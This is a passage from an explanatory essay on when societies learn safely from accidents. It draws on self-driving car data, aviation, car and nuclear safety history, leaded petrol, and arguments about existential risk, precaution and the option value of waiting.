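In this pair of scenarios, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them. They also tested a middle rule of waiting until the cars were 75 per cent safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing them at 10 per cent safer still saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

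Much of the result follows from the assumptions. The cars in the model are safer than human drivers from their first day on sale, so releasing them early does little harm. The software is also assumed to improve faster the more people use it. This is the second of the three arguments for trial and error, and the model doesn't test it. Kalra herself thought the best policy was probably somewhere between early release and waiting, because a bad crash could turn the public against the cars and stop the industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

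It would also have been hard to tell when a car was 10 per cent safer. Chance alone makes a count of 400 deaths vary by about 20 either way, and statisticians usually look for a difference of about twice that, or 10 per cent of the count. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers cause 400 deaths in 40 billion miles. Counting injury crashes would reveal a 10 per cent difference much sooner. In the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so they have 400 in only about 106 million miles.

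In 2020 nobody could buy a self-driving car of the kind RAND had imagined. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix that October and has since expanded. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury, a reduction of about 840 crashes. The comparison excludes motorways and covers places with little snow, and the distance is still too short to compare deaths alone.

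Waymo's cars are far safer than the ones in RAND's early scenario, and they arrived well before 2040. But Waymo tested them for years with people at the wheel, then expanded one city at a time. This record supports gradual release after long testing more than it supports selling cars that are barely better than human drivers.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence that wide use made its cars safer. Over the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. After nearly five times that distance, the figure is 93 per cent. Cars that already avoid nine in ten such crashes have little room to improve, but most of the improvement seems to have come before many people used them.

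One fault did appear in use. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off. The agency began investigating in October 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

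A year later the problem was still there. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. In one of the 19 violations in Austin, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo had updated its whole fleet within weeks, which no car maker could have done with seat belts in the 1950s, but the update had not fully fixed the fault.

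### Four conditions

Trial and error can work well for some technologies and badly for others. It depends on four conditions:

- The first harms are small enough to recover from. One faulty car can kill a few people before anyone understands the fault, whereas a reactor accident can empty a town.
- People detect the harm quickly. They notice a crash at once, but a cancer may take twenty years to appear and look like any other cancer.
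- Somebody can identify the cause. People in Los Angeles lived with smog for years before chemists traced it to car exhaust.
- Somebody has the power to change course and is willing to use it. American car makers knew how to make safer cars long before the law required them to.

The school-bus fault met the second condition and probably the first, since the Austin incidents were traffic violations, not collisions. Waymo could also change its cars. But the failed update suggests that its engineers had not found the whole cause, so a technology can meet three of the conditions and remain dangerous.

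The conditions also create a problem for anyone who defends trial and error on the ground that nobody can foresee harm, because relying on the first harms to be small requires a forecast. If people know nothing about a technology's dangers, they don't know that they will survive the first mistake.

A gradual release partly solves this, because it limits the harm without requiring anyone to predict it. Whatever is wrong with their software, three thousand driverless cars can kill only a limited number of people before someone takes them off the road. The limit holds because cars do not multiply by themselves and their owner can recall them.

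## How well did societies learn from accidents?

An airline passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated these worldwide figures, which MIT News' *Study* reports decade by decade. The table puts them next to the American road death rate near the middle of each period.

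| Period | Risk of death per airline boarding, worldwide | American road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 4.3 (1972) |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.8 (1982) |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 (1992) |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.5 (2002) |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 1.1 (2012) |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.3 (2020) |

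The units differ, so only the trends are comparable. Flying became 39 times safer over this half-century, and driving about three times safer. Drivers had far more accidents to learn from than airlines did, so a large number of accidents is not enough to ensure rapid improvement in safety.

### From a mountainside to a rule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The controller thought keeping clear of the mountains was the crew's job. Investigators found that pilots and controllers all over the country understood this kind of clearance differently.

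Investigators also found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ground. Because United had a confidential reporting scheme, the crew reported the mistake and the airline warned its other pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote the procedure and gave airlines about a year to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also wanted pilots to report near misses, but few would report them to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. Its analysts remove the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

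The investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress made fully independent in 1975. The board recommends rules to the FAA and others but cannot issue them, which leaves it free to criticise the FAA when the agency's controllers or regulations helped to cause a crash. Under an international treaty, the Chicago Convention, the purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. American courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things from it.

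The warning device measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it still gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Engineers then built a device that combined the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. The FAA required it on existing airliners by 2005, so solving most of the problem took thirty years.

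IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the reports that an international treaty required for accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa the figure was 19 per cent, and African airlines had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights against 1.32 worldwide. Missing reports can't be the whole explanation, because airlines in North Asia had the lowest rate, 0.16, although governments there had completed only 67 per cent of their reports. Airlines can learn from other countries' crashes if they and their regulators have the means to do so. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the least safe group of countries had about a one in 2.2 million chance of dying per boarding, 36.5 times the risk in the safest group. Around 2002, the risk for the world as a whole was already slightly lower than in the least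 safe group.

### A crash every week

In the mid-1990s Boeing and others warned that the world might soon see a major airline crash every week. Airlines were then making about 16 million flights a year and losing roughly 1.5 jets per million flights, or about 24 jets a year. If traffic doubled and the loss rate stayed the same, they would lose about 48. People in the industry worried that passengers would not tolerate such frequent news of crashes, even if each flight was as safe as before.

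In July 1996 a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island, and 230 people died. In February 1997 a presidential commission led by Vice President Al Gore recommended that government and industry cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet that goal. Its members went through old accident reports, listed what might have prevented each crash, and estimated how much risk each measure would remove and at what cost. Airlines adopted many of the best measures voluntarily. Later the team also used recorder data from ordinary flights to find dangerous approaches before one ended in a crash. It reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

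Traffic did double. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, and at the old rate airlines would have lost about 58 jets that year, more than one a week. The 51 accidents IATA recorded can't be compared with that forecast, because IATA counts any structural damage that costs over $1 million to repair. Many of the 51 were scraped tails and landing gear trouble, and only eight killed anyone.

The forecast of weekly crashes assumed that airlines would stop learning, although the risk had been halving every decade before the team existed. Some of the improvement would therefore have happened anyway, and safer aircraft were also replacing older ones. But in Barnett's figures the risk fell most, nearly threefold, between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, when the new measures were taking effect. The programme probably contributed to that drop. If so, the warning was useful, and it is a mistake to dismiss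 it as a foolish false alarm because the weekly crashes never came.

### The Washington collision

Between February 2009 and 29 January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. That evening, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was on an official route that in places left only about 75 feet vertically between helicopters and jets approaching one of the runways.

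People had foreseen the midair collision near Reagan National Airport. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes an earlier near miss, when an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. A working group formed afterward recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, Route 4, but the FAA did neither. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse them enough or act in time. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near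 major airports.

After the crash the FAA closed part of the route, and in January 2026 it issued an interim rule. The NTSB named the route's position and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations among the probable causes. Its final report made 50 recommendations, and six months later Homendy (2026) was still pressing for action on them in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. Airlines and regulators had built a very good system for collecting warnings, but it still depended on people acting on them.

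The collision also helped to make 2025 a bad year. IATA counted 394 deaths on board airliners, up from 244 in 2024. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers more types of airliner, counts 420 on board and 33 on the ground. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, put the rate for scheduled flights at 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about one in 12.8 million, which is close to Barnett's figure for 2018 to 2022. One Air India crash in Ahmedabad caused 260 of the year's deaths, so one year is weak evidence of a trend. Over five-year periods the trend still looks good, with IATA counting one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

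Far fewer people seem to have died on airliners in 2026. Oman Observer's *The world's worst air crashes in recent years* (2026) lists two crashes for the year up to late October, though it includes only notable ones. Two pilots died when a regional jet hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia airport, and five people died when a cargo jet overran a runway in Miami.

Even so, the American writer James Fallows argued that November that the foundations of the country's air safety may be cracking. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the NTSB publicly rebuked his article and insisted that flying remains "incredibly safe". Both could be right, because fatal crashes are now so rare that safety could worsen for years before the death toll showed it. Near misses are therefore better evidence, and they were already worrying before the Washington collision,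 when the death toll was still very low.

### Why Congress waited until 1966

Americans learned a lot about road safety without any federal standards for cars. Deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, or by about 4 per cent a year. Over that period, drivers became more experienced, states licensed them, and engineers built better roads, brakes and tyres. Congress passed its first general law on vehicle safety in 1966. From then until 2025, the death rate fell more slowly, by about 2.7 per cent a year, from 5.5 to 1.1.

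The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US federal car safety standards had saved no lives overall, because people in safer cars drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. The long-term trend in road deaths can't show whether he was right, since the early improvements may have been the easiest ones. Studies of particular devices provide better evidence. Researchers compared crashes in which only the driver wore a belt with crashes in which only the front passenger did, and found that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front of a car by about 45 per cent. Later studies of belt laws found little sign that drivers cancelled out the benefit by taking more risks.

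Progress had also stopped by the early 1960s. The death rate rose slightly between 1960 and 1966, and annual deaths rose from about 36,000 to about 51,000.

By then researchers had known for years how to make crashes less deadly. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 feet or more. He concluded that the body can survive great force if the force is spread out. In the 1950s his colleagues at Cornell University collected records of what injured people inside cars, such as steering columns, hard dashboards and doors that flew open.

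Road safety campaigns focused mostly on careless drivers, whom people in the business called "the nut behind the wheel". Police officers at a crash looked for whoever had broken the law and had little reason to ask why the steering column had gone through the driver's chest. Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts in 1956, Chevrolet outsold it, and car makers concluded that safety did not sell. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to design a car for collisions, because colliding was not a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning two years later.

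A scandal finally changed this. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate his life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to him at a televised Senate subcommittee hearing. Both houses of Congress passed the vehicle safety law that summer without a vote against it. The first of the new standards took effect in January 1968, and NHTSA credits the standards as a whole with preventing more than 860,000 deaths.

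### Ten years without seat belts

Volvo introduced the modern lap and shoulder belt in 1959, and simpler belts were older still, so the United States could have required belts in new cars from 1958 instead of 1968. A rough calculation of what such a delay costs goes like this:

1. About 30,000 people a year were dying inside cars. Ten years' worth of new cars without belts would account, over their lifetimes, for about ten years of those deaths, or 300,000.
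2. Suppose a belt saves 40 per cent of the people who wear one and would otherwise have died.
3. If 15 per cent of people wear belts, the delay costs 300,000 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 18,000 lives.
4. If 80 per cent wear them, it costs 300,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 96,000 lives.

The actual loss was probably nearer the lower figure, or below it. Most new American cars had front lap belts by about 1964, after several states began requiring them, but few people wore them. In the early 1980s, when nearly every car on the road had belts, only about one American in seven wore one. Years of seeing wrecks on the road had not persuaded the rest. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970, and New York became the first American state to do so in 1984. About nine in ten Americans now wear one.

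The same knowledge has spread unevenly between countries. In 2016 two safety groups crashed a new Nissan Tsuru, then one of the cheapest cars in Mexico, into a new Nissan Versa, the cheapest saloon the company sold in the United States. The Tsuru had an early-1990s design and no airbags. The crash would probably have killed its driver, while the Versa's driver would probably have walked away. Nissan knew how to build the safer car, but Mexican law did not yet require it to. In the week of the test, the company announced that it would stop making the Tsuru.

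The World Health Organization reported in 2023 that only 35 countries had laws covering all the main vehicle safety features. Road deaths were about 21 per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 8 in high-income ones. Differences in roads, hospitals and the number of motorcycles explain part of the gap, so better cars alone would not close it.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

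A near miss like United's preceded the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged his company to send its customers new instructions. The company had not done so when the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident.

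Regulators then ordered better control rooms, training and emergency plans. They also began searching records of ordinary faults for near-accidents, as the Lewis committee had recommended. The power companies set up an institute whose inspectors visit every American plant, grade it and pass on reports of what has gone wrong elsewhere. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the companies as "hostages of each other", because one more meltdown might have closed them all. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990, which suggests that operators were having far less trouble.

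Arguments over blame delayed learning from the Chernobyl accident. The reactor's control rods had graphite tips, so inserting the rods to stop the reactor could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers had observed this at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. After the 1986 explosion, Soviet officials blamed the operators, a court sent several of the plant's managers to prison, and a group of international experts at first largely accepted the official account. The group revised its report in 1992 and put much more weight on the reactor's design. Engineers had meanwhile changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type. In 1989, organizations that ran nuclear plants around the world founded an association to inspect one another's plants, because Soviet secrecy had hidden the earlier faults from nearly everyone.

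### The wave at Fukushima

The Fukushima plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts said that a very large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the coast, including opposite the plant. TEPCO's engineers applied this to the site in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. That July an executive decided to ask a committee of civil engineers to study the method, and left the defences as they were. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, most of which were in basements.

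Experts disagreed about the 2002 forecast, so the executives had some reason to doubt it, and a sea wall would have taken years to build. Japanese courts acquitted them of criminal negligence, ruling that the forecast was not reliable enough to have obliged them to stop the reactors, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2025. But TEPCO could have moved some generators uphill or fitted watertight doors for much less than the cost of a sea wall. The Rio Declaration warns against using uncertainty as a reason to postpone such measures. A parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO also held back because it feared that visible safety work would help people who were suing to close its plants.

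The regulator could have insisted, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power to the plant. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes Fukushima in a collection made up mostly of early warnings that nobody acted on.

Others had acted on the risk of flooding before the Fukushima accident. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant near Bordeaux and disabled some of its safety equipment. France then strengthened flood defences at its reactors. In Japan, the Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima and was hit by a wave about as high. An engineer who remembered stories of ancient tsunamis had insisted in the 1960s on building it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. In 2012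 Japan finally created a nuclear regulator outside the ministry.

### Who investigates, who pays and who gets the blame

| | Airlines | Cars | Reactors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who investigates | An independent board in many countries | Mostly the police | The owner and the regulator, with a special inquiry after a disaster |
| Who bears the cost of an unsafe design | Airlines, makers, insurers and passengers | Mostly crash victims and their insurers | The owner, then the public once the liability limit is reached |
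| Small failures | Very common, and pilots report them | Very common, but few people report them | Fairly common, but outsiders seldom hear of them |
| First suspect | The pilot, though investigators also ask why the pilot erred | The driver or the pedestrian | The operator |

Money explains much of this. A crash can ruin an airline and frightens its rivals' customers, and it also endangers the pilots. A reactor's owner can lose a plant worth billions in an accident. A car maker in 1960 lost nothing when a customer died against a hard dashboard, and might sell the family a replacement car.

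Car deaths also come one or two at a time. About 100 Americans die on the roads every day, equalling the death toll of the Washington collision every sixteen hours, but no independent board writes 50 recommendations about those deaths. Reactors, by contrast, have so few accidents that their operators must learn from stuck valves and floods, which look unimportant until somebody works out what they could have led to.

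Regulation deserves only part of the credit for safer flying. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) attributes to it most of the improvement in North American air safety from a one in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident per departure in 1959 to one in 29 million. But jets were replacing less reliable piston aircraft in those years, and airlines made many changes voluntarily. Public pressure can also produce a doubtful rule. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the families of the 50 dead persuaded Congress to require most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience. Both pilots in the crash had more than that, and the NTSB had not recommended the rule. The same campaign also won new limits on pilots' working hours, which were better justified because both pilots were probably tired.

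Still, people who knew about a danger often could not get it fixed until someone with power over the company or agency made it act. This happened with seat belts and the Tsuru, and more recently in aviation. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model only after most other countries had.

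## When does learning from harm come too late?

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators could ground the aircraft and engineers could repair it. But when a harm is slow and hidden, millions of people may suffer it before anyone can prove the cause, and a large enough disaster may leave nobody to make repairs.

### Leaded petrol

Car engines of the early 1920s tended to knock, meaning some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment and wasted power. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking and cost about a penny. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) names scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale who warned the company privately.

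In 1922 a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would probably hang in the air at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors about it. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that he still expected the average street to be almost free of lead. Sales of the petrol began in February 1923.

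The first people to die were workers who made the lead additive for gasoline. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. Others had died at factories in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths at the three sites, and Kovarik counts at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

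In November 1924 an editorial in *The New York Times* defended leaded petrol, which went on to poison children for decades, by comparing it with aircraft. Every flight put lives at risk, it said, yet "nobody suggests that the building of airplanes should cease". The editorial also relied on a claim that the public ran no measurable risk, which hardly anyone had tried to measure. The main evidence was an animal study that General Motors had paid a government bureau to carry out. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

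On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington for less than seven hours. Several doctors argued that the fuel's makers should have to prove it was safe. Frank Howard answered for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. His argument left the doctors to prove that it was dangerous. An Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, sided with the company, saying that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for any poisonings to appear.

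The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had explained a month earlier why such a test would fail. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

The additive's makers also falsely insisted that nothing else could do the job. In 1921 Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol, and two dozen other countries routinely used such blends. Lead was cheaper, but drivers in 1925 could have kept their cars without it by paying somewhat more for fuel.

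Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months they studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found some damaged blood cells but no obvious poisoning. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban. They added that longer exposure might do harm they had not been able to see. They also said the research "must not be allowed to lapse", but independent research then stopped for about forty years.

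One committee member had estimated the lead in city air at 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, based on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When the Public Health Service measured the air in three cities around 1961, it found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms, at least 70 times his estimate.

### Why it took so long to stop

Until the 1960s, most research on the safety of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, whose laboratory the industry funded. Kehoe treated the fuel as safe until someone proved otherwise, and his methods were unlikely to produce that proof. He compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too.

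The geochemist Clair Patterson offered another explanation in 1965. While working out the age of the Earth, he had found lead contamination in almost everything he measured. He argued that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Almost everyone was therefore exposed, and Kehoe had never had an unexposed group for comparison.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 then helped leaded petrol's opponents by chance. It required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and car makers chose to achieve them with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, regardless of lead's effects on health. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol overall, to protect health. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe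 how they drafted that rule as young officials, though their colleagues expected them to fail and the federal health department opposed them. The two based their case largely on lead in street dust, which children swallowed, and on higher blood lead levels in children living near busy roads.

Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges set aside the EPA's lead rule. In 1976 the full court reinstated it, holding that the law let the agency act before anyone had proved actual harm. The ruling ended the protection that a lack of proof had given leaded petrol since 1926.

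The most convincing evidence came later. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs. Bridbord and Hanson argue that nobody could have identified the effects of very low levels earlier, because virtually every American child had higher levels. That excuses part of the delay, but Needleman only needed to compare children with more lead to children with less. Researchers could have done that in the 1930s if someone other than Ethyl had funded them.

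Needleman observed in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that it had taken two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to take it out. Removing it from car petrol worldwide took nearly a century. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, credits United Nations agencies with completing the work. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small piston aircraft still use leaded fuel.

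Estimates of the damage are large but rough:

- The Nation (2000) calculated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.
- A 1985 EPA study, which the magazine also cites, put American deaths at up to 5,000 a year.
- Needleman and Gee cite a study that valued the fall in children's blood lead at $100 billion to $300 billion for the Americans born in each year, mainly because people with higher IQs earn more.
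- Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 an average of 2.6 IQ points each.

A few IQ points make little difference to most people, but they matter at the extremes. If the average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 per cent.

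Clark and Henderson had described both the harm and how slowly people would notice it, but detection still failed. This was partly because lead acts slowly and reached everyone, and partly because the company that would lose from bad news paid for the research. The power to act was also weak. Cities and states could ban sales, and several did, but Bridbord and Hanson point out that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear duty to protect the public from such a hazard. Because critics had to prove harm, sales could continue while evidence was lacking. If Ethyl had been required to pay for independent studies of children as a condition of selling the fuel, both sides could have had their answer decades earlier.

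### When nobody is left to learn

Leaded petrol permanently harmed individual children, but society could still correct the mistake, and children born after the petrol was gone carried much less lead. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot deal with a disaster that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody would get to learn from the error. He thought people's habits for coping with danger came from experience of things like wild animals, car accidents and Chernobyl, which were terrible for those they hurt but left humanity as a whole able to carry on.

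His argument is clearly right about the final disaster, but it is less helpful on the smaller failures that might come first. A stuck valve at one reactor could have taught operators how to prevent a meltdown at another, and near misses might likewise give warning of something much worse. That depends on whether smaller accidents of the same kind would precede the worst one, and whether people would recognise them as warnings. The absence of a final disaster so far is poor evidence of safety, since people can only look back from a world in which it hasn't happened.

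Even a small risk of ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery, becomes large if people keep taking it. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance of ruin each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

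In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that anyone who keeps taking such risks is certain to be ruined eventually. That is true if the risk stays the same, but not necessarily if it falls. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for ten years and then halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. But people would have to reduce the risk without ever seeing the disaster, which is much harder than improving seat belts.

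### Local harm and global harm

Taleb and colleagues use this arithmetic to decide when strict precaution applies. If the harm would stay local, they say, people should weigh risks and benefits as usual. If it could spread through a whole system and do irreversible global damage, the people who propose the activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and no benefit can make up for the risk. Unlike maximin, which always avoids the worst outcome, their strict precaution applies only when that outcome would be ruin.

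Car crashes fall outside the strict rule because one driver's fatal mistake does not make other drivers repeat it. The deaths happen in separate accidents, and the total changes little from one year to the next. Carbon dioxide is different because a billion cars emit it into the same atmosphere.

Their verdict on nuclear energy depends on how much of it is used. They think people understand the dangers of meltdowns and waste fairly well, and that an accident would damage a region rather than the planet. A country can therefore judge a small amount of nuclear power by its costs and benefits. For large amounts they would invoke the strict rule, because there might be a danger nobody has seen. They leave the question of how much is too much to further analysis.

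The first half of that verdict fits the record. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima forced people out of hundreds of square miles, but the rest of the world went on much as before. The second half is hard to apply, because the world has over 400 reactors and it isn't obvious why ten times as many would turn regional accidents into a global one. The verdict also leaves out the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a more likely route to global disaster.

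Genetically modified crops fail their test, because such plants can breed with wild ones and farmers grow the same few varieties over vast areas. This conclusion seems hasty, since something can spread everywhere without causing ruin. Lead from petrol spread across the northern hemisphere and did great harm, but it never threatened to end civilisation. To do so, a crop would have to spread and also destroy something people could not live without, and the second condition needs separate evidence.

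Another problem is that they treat ruin as infinitely bad because it lasts for ever, but treat benefits as finite. A benefit can also last for ever, if it prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened. And if ruin is infinitely bad, a one in ten chance of it has the same expected value as a one in a billion chance, minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer option. It would be better to compare the chances of ruin directly, or to treat ruin as extremely but finitely bad.

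### What waiting is worth

Most irreversible harm falls well short of ruin, and economists have a more exact way to think about delay in such cases. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a developer should build on a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that a developer who expects to learn more about the costs later should be more reluctant to build now, even if he cares only about expected value, because building gives up the option value of leaving the land alone.

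Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it still brings 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 60 in the second unless people can withdraw it. Suppose also, for now, that they will know by the second period whether it is harmful.

| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
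| Adopt now, with no way to withdraw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw if it is harmful | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

Waiting is worth 8 and adopting now is worth 6, though someone who had to choose between now and never would still adopt. If *p* is the chance of harm, adopting now without a way back is worth 20 − 70*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. Waiting is therefore better than adopting now whenever *p* is above one in six. Between one in six and two in seven, adopting now still has a positive expected value, so it is better than never adopting.

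Being able to withdraw adds more value than delaying does. It raises the value of adopting now from 6 to 18, so it can make sense to spend money on keeping a technology reversible. By this measure, the car was a better bet in 1905, when a town could still have given it up easily, than in 1960.

The answer changes if using the technology is the only way to discover the harm, because people who wait then learn nothing. In the second period they face the same 20 per cent chance, and adopting would be worth −4. They therefore stay out and get 0. Adopting now is worth 6, so it is the better choice even though they can't withdraw.

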